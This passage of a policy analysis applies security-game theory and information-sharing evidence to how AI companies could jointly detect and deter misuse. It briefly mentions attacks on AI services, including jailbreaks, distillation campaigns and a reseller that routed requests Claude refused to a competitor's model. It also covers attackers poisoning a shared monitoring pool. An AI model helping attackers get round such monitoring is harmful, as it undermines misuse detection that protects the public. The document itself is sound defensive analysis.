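If the targets differ, the loss can be arbitrarily large. In an example with the same two companies and three targets, the plugin is so tempting that the attacker will strike it unless an investigator is always there. An attack on the plugin leaves the companies with a payoff of 0 whether or not an investigator is present. An attack on either product leaves them with 9 if an investigator is present and 1 if not.

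With a joint schedule, the companies toss a coin each day to decide whose investigator checks the plugin, and the other company's investigator checks its own product. Each product has an investigator half the time, so the companies get 5 on average. Without the shared coin toss, the plugin is safe only if one company sends its investigator there every day. That company's product then has no coverage, so the attacker strikes it and the companies get 1. The ratio is 5, and it grows without limit as the 9 is increased.

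These ratios depend on which outcome is scored as zero. Jiang and colleagues score the worst possible outcome as zero, so the ratio compares how much better than that outcome the defenders do with and without a joint schedule.

Separate random draws can reduce the defenders' payoff even more when they have to match one another's choices. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) shows that when a team faces an adversary, and each of the n players, including the adversary, has m possible actions, acting independently can divide the team's payoff by as much as m^(n − 2), but no more. Suppose three companies succeed only if they all investigate the network the attacker is using, out of ten suspicious ones, on the same day. They succeed one time in ten if they share a random draw, but one time in a thousand, a hundred times less often, if they draw separately.

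### Defenders who plan one after another

The price of miscoordination is defined for defenders who at least choose their probabilities together. Jiang and colleagues call a more pessimistic version the price of sequential commitment. In it, defenders plan one after another, and each takes the earlier plans into account but ignores the defenders still to come. The loss then has no upper limit, even when all targets are identical.

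Suppose two companies have nine products each, and all 18 matter equally to both companies. In a day, each investigator can check either all nine of their own company's products or just one of the other company's. If both investigators check their own company's products, all 18 are checked.

Company 1 plans first, as if alone. To make the least covered of the 18 products as safe as possible, it divides its time equally among ten options: covering its own nine products together, or covering any one of the other nine. Every product gets 10% coverage. Company 2 sees that no product is safer than another and does the same. Together they cover each product 19% of the time, although they could cover every product all the time if each company protected its own nine. Coverage falls further as the number of products per company grows.

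The companies can avoid this loss without a shared coin toss by agreeing once that each will look after its own products. That gives them full coverage, so the price of miscoordination in this example is 1. The whole loss comes from each company planning as if the other did not exist.

Jiang and colleagues also prove a limit on the loss from planning in sequence when targets are identical and every defender can reach every target. If each defender can cover at most k targets at once, coverage falls by a factor of at most about 1.58k.

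### Patrol boats in Boston

The proofs describe worst cases, so Jiang and colleagues also simulated patrols on a map of Boston's port. Two defenders each had one boat, which left its base, spent two units of time at each target it checked, and had to return within a time limit. The researchers drew the targets' values at random 100 times and averaged the ratios. The table gives the highest average across all time limits.

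| Values of the targets | Independent schedules | Planning in sequence, worst order |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 1.04 | 1.75 |
| Very uneven | 1.43 | 3.35 |

When the targets had similar values, the defenders lost almost nothing by scheduling independently. Jiang and colleagues based the uneven values on their worst-case proof, placing the most tempting targets in the area both boats could reach, so 1.43 is probably towards the high end for two boats. They did not simulate more than two defenders because it required too much computation.

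The losses were largest at intermediate time limits. Boats on short patrols rarely met, so they had little to coordinate. On very long patrols, a joint schedule could already cover everything, so more time helped only the uncoordinated boats.

Jiang and colleagues consider sequential planning the more realistic model but suggest that even this may be optimistic. Both models still assume that every defender cares equally about every target.

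### Defenders who protect only themselves

That assumption seldom fits companies. Lou and Vorobeychik point out in *Equilibrium Analysis of Multi-Defender Security Games* that corporations secure their own assets without necessarily caring much about anyone else's. In a fuller treatment, *Multidefender Security Games* (2015), Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik find that such defenders tend to protect themselves too much.

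In the baseline model, each of n companies has one target and loses v if an attack on it succeeds. Full coverage costs c, so covering the target with probability q costs cq. The attacker always strikes exactly once, at the least covered target, and chooses at random if several are tied.

Suppose all the companies choose the same q, below 1. Each then has a 1/n chance of being the victim and an expected loss of v(1 − q)/n + cq. A company that raises its coverage slightly sends the attacker elsewhere, saving v(1 − q)/n at almost no extra cost. Every company has the same reason to do this, so no common level below 1 is stable. Unequal levels aren't stable either, because a company with more coverage than the least protected one can save money by cutting back slightly and still avoid the attack.

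Full coverage is stable if v is at least c. A company that cut its coverage to q would certainly attract the attack, so it would save c(1 − q) but lose v(1 − q) on average.

The group as a whole faces only one attack, so it can lose at most v, while full coverage costs nc. It should buy full coverage only if v is at least nc, and otherwise none. When v is below nc but still high enough that selfish companies all buy coverage, they spend nc to prevent a loss of v. The price of anarchy, here the selfish total cost divided by the lowest possible total cost, is therefore nc/v. With v = 10 and c = 1, ten companies waste nothing, but a hundred spend 100 to prevent a loss of 10.

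If v is less than c, the model has no exact equilibrium. In the closest approximation, each company covers its target with probability v/c, and the price of anarchy is n + 1 − v/c. If each company has k targets instead of one, full coverage is stable when v is at least kc. The price of anarchy is then nkc/v, or 1 if v is at least nkc.

### Why the ratio can level off

The price of anarchy grows in proportion to n only because a company that escapes attack and buys no coverage loses nothing. In a more general model, Lou and colleagues give each target a payoff Ω when nobody attacks it. If Ω is negative, for example because every company has some unavoidable losses, the price of anarchy approaches 1 − c/Ω as the number of companies grows.

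The table again uses v = 10 and c = 1. It compares no background loss with a background loss of 2 per company (Ω = −2). The figures come from Lou and colleagues' formulas, and the last column is a further calculation from them.

| Companies | Price of anarchy, no background loss | Price of anarchy, background loss of 2 each | Wasted by the group in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
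| 100 | 10 | 1.43 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.49 | 990 |

Total waste keeps growing with the number of companies, even though the ratio levels off, which Lou and colleagues call particularly surprising. Both totals in the ratio include background losses that also grow with the number of companies, and these pull the ratio towards a constant. Each selfish company wastes nearly 1 whether or not those losses are included.

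Deterrence is a more important limit on over-protection, but the model leaves it out because its attacker always strikes somewhere. If the attacker instead gains 5 from a success and loses 20 if caught, as in the first two-by-two game, it refrains when every company's coverage is just above 20%. No company then gains by adding coverage, because there is no attack to divert to another company. A company that cut its coverage below 20% would become the only attractive target. Companies therefore stop at about 20% coverage instead of 100%, and a hundred of them spend about 20 in total instead of 100. This calculation combines Lou and colleagues' costs with the earlier deterrence condition and is not a published result.

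### When an attack can spread

Over-protection is also less likely when an attack on one company can spread to others. Lou and colleagues simulated networks of 64 targets in which a successful attack spread along each link with some probability. They divided the targets among different numbers of owners and searched for approximate equilibria.

When attacks seldom spread, the results resembled those of the baseline model, with owners over-protecting more as ownership became more divided. When attacks spread easily, owners mostly protected too little. An owner who diverted an attack to a neighbouring target gained little if the attack could return through the network, and much of the benefit of protecting a central target went to other owners.

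Under-protection was worst with a moderate number of owners. When each target had a separate owner, under-protection and over-protection partly cancelled out, and protection came close to the best level for the group. But on three sections of real power grids, over-protection was the main problem even when attacks spread fairly easily. Which error dominates therefore depends on the shape of the network as well as on how easily attacks spread. Nobody seems to have mapped the corresponding links among AI companies.

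### When no plan is exactly stable

Predictions about selfish defenders depend on what the defenders expect an attacker to do when two targets are equally attractive. With a single defender, theorists usually assume that the attacker chooses the target the defender would rather see attacked. Lou and colleagues show why this assumption fails with two defenders. If each expects the attacker to strike the other, both may leave their targets uncovered, and one of them must be wrong. Lou and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker chooses at random.

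Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Defenders*, model defenders who have fixed budgets, can cover any target, may value the targets differently and expect the worst. An exact equilibrium may not exist. Suppose the attacker finds targets A and B equally attractive, and a defender would rather see B attacked but, expecting the worst, assumes the attack will fall on A. The defender can draw the attack to B by moving a little coverage away from it. Moving less coverage is better because it leaves B safer, but moving none has no effect, so no choice is best. Gan and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a given game has an exact equilibrium is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for all large games.

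Approximate equilibria always exist, however, if every defender wants every attack to fail. For any ε above zero, the defenders have a set of plans in which none of them can gain more than ε by changing only its own plan. Gan and colleagues compare the targets to connected water tanks, which defenders fill with coverage until the attacker finds all the targets worth striking equally attractive. In the simplest case, each defender first covers the targets it most wants to keep safe. A defender with no coverage left to add can redirect the attack only by taking coverage from one of those targets, which draws the attack to a target it values at least as much as the one it was trying to protect.

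Lou and colleagues' model gives a weaker guarantee because its defenders pay for every unit of coverage. When v is less than c, some company can always gain at least v(c − v)/(cn) by changing its plan. With v = 0.5, c = 1 and a hundred companies, this minimum is 0.0025, or half a percent of a target's value. Companies are unlikely to reorganise their investigators for a gain that small, so the lack of an exact equilibrium is probably a minor problem in practice.

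Song, Ling and Fang (2023) prove in *Multi-defender Security Games with Schedules* that schedules covering several targets at once can rule out an equilibrium, even in quite restricted games. If a resource may skip any part of its schedule, an equilibrium exists, and with two defenders a computer can find it efficiently. This condition holds for an investigator who can stop halfway down a list, but not for an audit that counts only when complete.

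### Paying defenders for catches

Selfish defenders do not always do worse than a central planner. *How Many Attackers Can Selfish Defenders Catch?* (Mavronicolas, Monien and Papadopoulou, 2018; first version 2008) models a network in which each attacker chooses one computer and each defender guards one link, which protects the computers at both ends. Defenders earn a reward for each attacker they catch and share it equally when several catch the same one.

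For example, suppose nine companies form three groups of three, and a guard can watch any two companies in the same group at a time. With three guards, one in each group, every company has a guard two-thirds of the time. This is the best three guards could do under any plan, and is also a Nash equilibrium. With six guards, two in each group, every company always has a guard.

With five guards, the defenders never reach the standard that Mavronicolas and colleagues set. Five guards can watch up to ten companies, so the standard requires them to protect all nine all the time. But each group needs two guards for full protection, so one group is always short of guards. Mavronicolas and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the number of guards is more than half the number of computers but too small to cover every computer at once. They call the result somewhat paradoxical, since fewer guards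 can sometimes meet their standard. A central planner with five guards could not protect all nine companies either, so the defenders' selfishness does not cause the shortfall.

Rewarding guards for catches therefore removes one reason for over-protection, because a guard gains from going where attackers are but not from pushing them elsewhere. However, Mavronicolas and colleagues consider only the best equilibrium for each network and leave the worst as an open problem. Even with few guards, the best standard is achievable only on some networks.

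### Which results carry over to AI companies

None of these models was built for AI companies, so applying them takes some judgement. They fit automated checks least well. If a monitor reads every request, there is nothing to schedule, and each check costs so little that selfish companies can waste very little. If full coverage costs a thousandth of what a successful attack would cost, Lou and colleagues' formula gives no waste for up to a thousand companies. The group's main problem is then weak evidence, which joint scheduling cannot fix. But the cost of a check has to include its false alarms, so a monitor that is cheap to run may be expensive in this model if it often blocks honest users.

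Human investigators are scarce enough for the models to apply. But if they can look only at their own company's traffic, two companies can never cover the same target, so choosing targets through a joint random draw gains nothing and the price of miscoordination is exactly 1. Coordinated scheduling can help only where companies can check the same thing, such as a plugin, an open-source library or a reseller that opens accounts with several of them.

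Even there, security games may overstate the loss, because a second check of the same target has no value in these models. If each investigator in the plugin example notices an attack only half the time, a second check has some value. The best independent plan then detects an attack 32.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for the joint schedule, so the loss from separate scheduling falls from about 7% to 3%.

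Companies over-protect only when the attacker targets some of them and leaves others alone. The reseller for biology researchers did this when it sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. But an attacker with automated tools may strike many companies at once. If it strikes the L least covered of n companies, the same reasoning as before gives a price of anarchy of nc/(Lv), or 1 if Lv is at least nc. With a hundred companies, v = 10 and c = 1, the price is 10 for a single strike, 2 for five strikes and 1 for ten or more. At these values, the criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days would have left little room for over-protection. If the attacker strikes everyone, no company can push the attack elsewhere, so each buys as much coverage as the group would want it to.

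Whether attackers can see the defences also matters more when they strike several targets. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that if the attacker strikes only one target and defensive resources can skip parts of their schedules, the defender's best plan to announce is also an equilibrium plan when the attacker cannot see it. The defender therefore doesn't need to know how much the attacker can observe. This does not always hold when the attacker strikes two or more targets.

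In one example, a defender has one resource and three targets, and the attacker can strike two of them. The defender loses 11 if the first target is attacked, or 10 if that target is covered. It loses 3 for an attack on either of the others, or nothing if the attacked target is covered. If the attacker can see the plan, the defender should cover the first target two-thirds of the time. The attacker then strikes the other two, and the defender loses 5 on average. If the attacker cannot see the plan, it strikes the first target anyway, so the defender does better to divide its time between the other two and loses 12.5 on average. Similarly, investigators assigned to a company's most sensitive system may prevent more harm by being visible than by catching anyone.

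The price of miscoordination also leaves out what may be the largest gain from working together, because it holds fixed which accounts each defender can investigate. Suppose two companies each have 100 suspicious accounts a day. Company 1 has enough staff to investigate 90 of them and Company 2 enough for 10. An attacker with one account will choose Company 2 and face a 10% chance of investigation. If staff could work at either company, they could investigate 50 accounts at each, and the attacker would face a 50% chance at both. But Company 2 would have to let Company 1's staff read its customers' conversations, and Company 1 would have to accept less protection.

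## Why defenders agree or refuse to share, and what sharing has achieved

If the two companies in the last example shared their investigators, Company 1's coverage would fall from 90% to 50%, so it has a reason to refuse. Even when sharing would help every company, each may hold back and hope to benefit from what the others share.

### Why a company may withhold

Suppose two companies can each share their reports of attacks or withhold them. Receiving the other's reports adds 5 to a company's payoff. Sharing its own subtracts 2, for staff time, legal advice and the risk of exposing customers' data. These numbers are invented, and the table lists Company 1's payoff first.

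| | Company 2 shares | Company 2 withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 shares | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| Company 1 withholds | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

Each company is better off by 2 if it withholds, whatever the other does. Both therefore withhold and get nothing, although each would gain 3 if both shared.

Companies can have a reason to share if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose they choose every month, and each permanently stops sharing with a partner that withholds. Withholding then earns 5 once and nothing afterwards, while sharing earns 3 every month. Companies do better by sharing if next month's payoff counts for more than 40% as much as this month's. The threat to stop sharing works only if companies can tell when a partner is withholding, but a partner that reports no attacks may have seen none.

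Rivalry can eliminate the benefit of mutual sharing, as it does when a company loses 0.6 for every 1 that its rival gains from the reports. A 1% chance of a leak that costs 300 in lawsuits and lost customers also eliminates the benefit.

Economists disagree about how sharing affects security spending. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) find that firms that share information spend less on their own security. Their security can still improve, but without extra incentives each firm tries to free-ride on the others. In *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) find that sharing and spending reinforce each other, and that sharing is more valuable in more competitive industries. In their model, customers reward firms for better security. This assumption may fit AI companies that sell to banks or hospitals,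 but customers can hardly tell whether a provider shares its attack reports.

### Who gains when another company joins

Attackers who avoid a pool create another conflict of interest. In the earlier example, an attacker divides a total trace of 30 among a hundred companies and knows which of them pool their evidence. If an alarm from anyone stops the attack before it does harm, each company's expected harm is proportional to its trace multiplied by the chance that nobody raises an alarm. The table shows the results, which are calculated from the earlier figures and not taken from a published source.

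| Companies in the pool | Expected harm per member | Expected harm per outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 70 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| 80 | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| 90 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.03 | – |

Outsiders always gain by joining, but the existing members may not want them. A pool of 50 companies protects its members very well because the other 50 absorb almost the whole attack. As the pool grows, fewer outsiders remain to target, so the attacker sends more of the attack to members. Better detection outweighs this only when the pool is nearly complete. Members who care only about themselves might therefore stop recruiting at half the industry, even though a complete pool does far more for the group. They have a better reason to recruit if a larger pool would deter the attack altogether.

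### What a coordination scheme should do

Companies could hand their investigators to a coordinator, who asks each company how much it cares about each target and then decides where everyone goes. Gan, Elkind and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanism Design for Defense Coordination in Security Games*, ask whether such a scheme can have four properties:

- **Efficiency:** no other plan would make one defender better off without making another worse off.
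- **A guarantee:** every defender does at least as well as it would without coordination.
- **Truthfulness:** no defender gains by misreporting what it cares about.
- **Stability:** if defenders keep control of their own resources, none gains by departing from the coordinator's recommendation.

The guarantee needs a benchmark, because uncoordinated defenders may have several equilibria. Suppose two companies each guard their own product all the time. Every attack fails, but each company would still rather the attacker target the other's product. The attacker is indifferent, so an attack on either product is an equilibrium. Each company's best equilibrium is the other's worst, so no scheme can give both their best. Gan and colleagues therefore guarantee only that no defender does worse than in its worst equilibrium.

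Even the weak guarantee conflicts with truthfulness when there are three or more targets. The proof treats the choice of which target is attacked as an election in which the targets are the candidates and the defenders vote. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if any of three or more candidates can win and no voter ever gains by lying, one voter must be a dictator who always gets their first choice. Under the guarantee, if every defender ranks the same target first, the scheme must choose it, so any target can win. A truthful scheme would therefore have a dictator, whose favourite may be the target that another defender least wants attacked. Without coordination, that other defender could guard the target full-time and send the attacker elsewhere, so the scheme leaves that defender worse off.

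The other three properties are incompatible even without truthfulness. Gan and colleagues show this with an example that has five targets and three defenders with one resource each. The attacker gains 1 from a successful attack on target A, B or C and 0.7 from one on D or E. Without coordination, the attacker always attacks B. Given the defenders' preferences, a coordinator can meet the guarantee only by keeping the attack on B.

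An efficient plan makes all five targets equally attractive to the attacker by covering A, B and C about 66% each and D and E about 51% each. (The paper prints higher figures that add up to more than three resources, but the argument holds with the corrected ones.) Two of the defenders would rather see D or E attacked than B. If the coordinator told either of them to guard D or E, that defender would stay away to draw the attack there. Only the third defender will guard those two targets, and one resource can give D and E at most 100% coverage in total. The efficient plan needs 102%, so the defenders will not follow it.

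Several less ambitious schemes are still possible:

| Scheme | Efficient | Nobody worse off | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One defender decides | yes | no | yes |
| Maximise the total benefit, subject to the guarantee | yes | yes | no |
| Improve on a known equilibrium | yes | yes | yes, in a special case |

The second scheme first calculates what would happen without coordination. Then, for each target, it looks at plans that would draw the attack there and leave no defender worse off than they would be without coordination, and finds the one with the highest total payoff for the defenders. It then picks the best of these plans. A computer can do this quickly, but a company can gain by lying about its preferences.

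The third scheme starts from the defenders' current behavior. It keeps the attack aimed at the same target and uses the resources saved by avoiding overlap to protect that target as well as possible. The coordinator doesn't ask anyone for their preferences, so nobody can lie about them. The special case requires that the current arrangement is an equilibrium, that every target has some protection but not full protection, and that each defender's ranking of the targets doesn't depend on how well the targets are guarded.

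This third scheme is probably the most realistic for AI companies, which are unlikely to tell a rival's coordinator which of their products matter most. They could start by removing duplicate checks of a shared plugin, without negotiating over everything else they protect. None of these schemes uses money. Payments could compensate a company that loses from a joint plan, but the companies would have to agree on how much each pays.

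### Coalitions

Defenders who cannot all agree may still cooperate in smaller groups. *Coalition Formation in Multi-defender Security Games* (Mutzari, Gan and Kraus, 2021) models defenders who can form coalitions that each act as one defender. An arrangement is stable if no group can break away and be sure of making all its members better off, however the remaining defenders respond.

Researchers have proved that a coalition of all the defenders can always be stable, and that a computer can quickly find a joint plan that makes it stable. Every stable arrangement is efficient. Finding all the stable arrangements is NP-hard even with two defenders, but the defenders need to find only one.

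This result is more hopeful than the impossibility results because it also assumes that the coalition knows what each member wants and that its members carry out the joint plan. Mutzari and colleagues suggest contracts as one way to enforce cooperation. Their definition of stability also assumes that the remaining defenders would take revenge on any group that leaves by choosing a plan that makes at least one deserter worse off.

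AI companies could exclude a company that leaves the group from future reports, but they would be unlikely to weaken their own defences just to redirect an attack. Without a believable threat of retaliation, some groups that stay together in the model might break up. A contract with a fixed penalty for leaving would be a safer basis for cooperation.

### Phishing sites that rivals already knew about

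The clearest evidence of the harm from withholding information comes from firms that banks hire to remove phishing websites, which imitate a bank to steal customers' passwords. Each firm compiles its own list of these sites and treats it as a trade secret.

For *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing*, Moore and Clayton (2008) collected six months of phishing site lists from several sources, including two firms hired to take such sites down, and monitored when each site disappeared. Each firm never learned, or learned late, of many sites that imitated its own clients and that others had already found, so these sites stayed online longer. Moore and Clayton contrast this with the antivirus industry, where competitors routinely exchange malware samples.

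The study estimates what sharing could have achieved rather than comparing firms before and after they began to share. Its finding should still apply well to AI companies that withhold threats they have already identified, such as a working jailbreak or a reseller of fraudulent accounts. The study is less informative about pooling weak evidence, because a phishing site is easy to recognise once someone points it out.

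In *The Phish-Market Protocol*, Moran and Moore (2010) propose a way to pay firms for sharing. A firm that receives a list of phishing sites pays only for those that affect its own clients and that it did not already know about. Cryptography keeps each firm's client list and existing knowledge private. In the payoff table above, a payment of more than 2 for a useful set of reports would make sharing the better choice whatever the other company did. The payment would also reward companies for finding new attacks, work that free-riding discourages.

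### Intrusion alerts from 1,700 networks

Katti, Krishnamurthy and Katabi (2005), in *Collaborating Against Common Enemies*, examined logs from 1,700 intrusion detection systems, which watch networks for signs of attack. About 20% of the attacking internet addresses had targeted more than one network, and these accounted for more than 40% of all alerts.

The attacks usually reached different networks within minutes of each other, so an occasional exchange of blocklists would have come too late. The networks also fell into lasting groups of about four to six that had attackers in common with one another but almost none with other groups. Sharing information within such a group gave nearly the same benefit as sharing it with all 1,700 networks.

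If AI companies also fall into small groups with the same attackers, each may need only a few partners, which would make free-riding easier to spot and leaks less likely. But attackers of AI services may choose targets differently. The criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies hit far more than a group of six, but took four days, so a daily exchange of warnings could have helped. Internet addresses are also a weak way to link attackers who can rotate through thousands of accounts. The study measures how much attackers overlap, which limits what sharing can achieve, but it doesn't measure how many attacks sharing would stop.

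### Banks that pool payments

Money laundering is a closer match for attacks assembled from harmless-looking pieces. A launderer can move money through several banks so that no single bank sees anything unusual. *Project Aurora* (2023), from the Bank for International Settlements, tested joint monitoring on artificial payment data. Joint monitoring found up to three times as many laundering networks as banks working alone, with up to 80% fewer false alarms.

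These results are best cases from a simulation whose designers knew where the laundering was. Both banks in a transfer have a record of it, which connects the two accounts, whereas requests to two AI companies leave no such link. Banks must also verify their customers' identities, which makes it harder to open accounts in bulk. AI companies would probably benefit less from sharing unless they could link accounts by other means.

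In 2020 five Dutch banks founded a company called Transactie Monitoring Nederland to monitor their combined payments. The banks decided to end the joint monitoring in 2024, citing restrictions in the EU's new anti-money-laundering rules.

### Shared libraries of known content

Online platforms have for years exchanged hashes, short digital fingerprints of known images, videos or texts, so that each platform can recognise material another has already found. Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, describe two US-based clearinghouses, one for child sexual abuse material and the other the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which had over 2.3 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items by early 2024.

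These examples show that competitors can run a shared system for years, though the size of a library doesn't measure how much harm it prevents. The competitors agree on what to look for, and a hash reveals little about any customer. AI companies could share known jailbreaks in a similar way. But Kelley and colleagues note that new material can evade hash detection. An attacker with an AI model can easily produce new wordings of a jailbreak.

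### How AI companies share now

The main sharing arrangement among AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Its director, Meserole (2026), told Congress in June that its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the firms signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks and poisoned data, and capabilities of concern include help with biological weapons or hacking.

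The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that sharing is voluntary and that the members' lawyers helped define what it covers. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have since exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this has improved their security, but it gives no measurements that outsiders could use to check the improvement.

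In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google said they were using the Forum to share ways of detecting distillation, according to *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, which cites Bloomberg. Almost all the copying that Anthropic reported in September happened after that announcement. The sharing did not end the campaigns, though they might have been larger without it.

Most of what the Forum describes is information that a company has already recognised as important, so it resembles the phishing lists more than the weak evidence used in pooled monitoring. The Forum's public descriptions mention neither joint suspicion scores nor a common record of what each person has obtained. The Forum also has six members, which leaves out many AI companies, including some that attackers can use when a member refuses them.

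Several groups proposed broader arrangements in 2026. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends that the US Department of Homeland Security set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, where leading developers and national security agencies would exchange threat intelligence. Other industries already have such centres. In July, *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argued for an AI threat fusion centre.

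In August, the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group linked to Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers a report that urged the US government to make that designation, which would make more federal help available to the industry.

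Companies have endorsed sharing more readily than they have committed to it. More than a hundred companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed an open letter in August that asked security and technology vendors to share threat intelligence. The letter contained no deadlines, spending pledges or measurable targets, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to scale* (Riley, 2026). It identifies the best outcome in the payoff table but does not change the companies' payoffs.

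### What competition law allows

Competition law makes companies cautious about cooperating with rivals. US courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that most safety cooperation would probably pass that test. Sharing incident reports and testing one another's models are unlikely to raise serious concerns. Sharing prices, release dates or customer data is riskier because it could help companies coordinate their business. But a company may still decide that even a small risk of investigation outweighs its share of the benefit. Felstead notes that Anthropic asked US regulators in 2024 to clarify which kinds of safety cooperation they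 allow.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already reduces the antitrust risk of joint research. Courts must apply the rule of reason to qualifying ventures, and companies that notify the authorities can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Felstead thinks joint work on safety tests would probably qualify. The Act covers companies that make or carry out a contract, so informal cooperation may fall outside it.

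Shared blocking may be legally riskier than shared information. If rivals agree to refuse any customer whom one of them has banned, the arrangement could look like a group boycott. A company that receives a warning and decides for itself is safer. This favours a system that shares evidence and lets each member decide whom to block.

### What security and privacy law allow

The main US law on sharing security information is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), it lets companies exchange indicators of cyber threats with one another and with the government, and protects them from liability for some kinds of monitoring and sharing. It also exempts such exchanges between companies from antitrust law.

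The Act fits some AI attacks better than others. It was written for evidence such as a malicious email or a stolen access key. Its definition of a threat excludes actions that only violate a consumer's terms of service, so it may not cover some distillation campaigns. Companies must also remove personal information that they know has no direct connection to a threat. Pooled monitoring reveals that connection only after companies combine their evidence, so they may have the most difficulty sharing much of the evidence that would be most useful.

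The Act has also lapsed several times in the past two years, and it will expire again on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it, according to Matishak (2026) in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*. A bill introduced in the House on December 8 would extend it briefly. Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that three dozen business groups pressed Congress in November to renew it. DiMolfetta (2026) says in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that they want the liability protections to last through 2035.

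A law that could lapse every few months is a poor basis for a shared system that takes years to build. It also weakens cooperation in the repeated game, because the threat of losing a partner's future reports matters less to companies if the sharing may soon end anyway.

A US presidential task force on AI met on November 12 and discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. It also discussed standards for how AI developers report incidents and share security information. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, describes these as possible approaches, not adopted rules. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) had also called for clearer legal frameworks and protections for sharing in an issue brief in May.

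Privacy law also limits what companies can share. In the EU, companies need a legal basis to share personal data and may share only what their purpose requires. The General Data Protection Regulation recognises network security as a legitimate interest, but that does not permit companies to hand over every customer's conversations in case some turn out to matter. Sharing only summaries is easier to justify legally. In the earlier example, a hundred companies that reported only whether their scores were above normal still detected the attack 75% of the time.

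### False alarms that spread

Sharing also spreads mistakes. Suppose an honest person uses ten AI services, each with a 0.1% chance of wrongly blocking them. Without sharing, the person loses an average of 0.01 services. With shared blocking, one mistake cuts them off from all ten, so the average loss rises tenfold to 0.1 services. Someone who depends on AI for work could find it hard to earn a living after losing every service at once.

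The companies could wait until two of them have separately blocked a person before the others follow. If their mistakes are independent, the average loss falls back to about 0.01. But companies that use similar monitors may make the same mistake about the same person, so the second block may add little protection. An appeal that corrects the record everywhere would help in either case.

### Poisoned reports

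The pool also has to trust its members' reports. An attacker who controls one member could hide an attack by reporting a very low suspicion score, or cause a false alarm by reporting a very high one. The table shows how this affects the earlier pooled test, with a hundred companies, a total trace of 30 and a false-alarm probability of 5%. In the last two rows, the pool caps each score at 3 standard deviations from normal in either direction.

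| Reports from dishonest members | Attack detected if they report low scores | False alarm if they report high scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 5% |
| One member, 20 standard deviations from normal | 25% | 64% |
| One member, limited to 3 | 85% | 9% |
| Ten members, limited to 3 each | 2% | 92% |

Limiting each score makes a single dishonest member almost harmless and barely affects honest members, whose scores rarely exceed the limit. It does not help against ten dishonest members who act together. A pool that admits anyone who fills in a form would therefore be easy to defeat, especially if an attacker could register several small companies. A competitor could also send false reports to get a rival's customers blocked.

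Honest reports can also overwhelm a shared system. Kelley and colleagues describe a day in 2023 when one viral meme led to a million reports to the US clearinghouse for child abuse material. The clearinghouse coped only because software could group the duplicates.

### One point of failure

A central pool is an attractive target because a thief who broke into it might obtain customers' conversations from every member company and learn which attacks the companies had noticed. The companies can reduce this risk by keeping the underlying logs themselves and storing only summaries in the pool for a short time.

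The pool can also stop working. In the earlier mixed scheme, the pooled test detects the evenly spread attack 89% of the time. If the pool goes down, the separate tests detect the attack only 3% of the time, because their share of the false-alarm allowance is 1%. The companies can raise the detection rate to 13% by giving the separate tests the whole 5% allowance during an outage. An attacker who can cause an outage, or who learns of one, would still have a good reason to strike then, so the companies should keep their traffic records and run the pooled test on them once the system is back.
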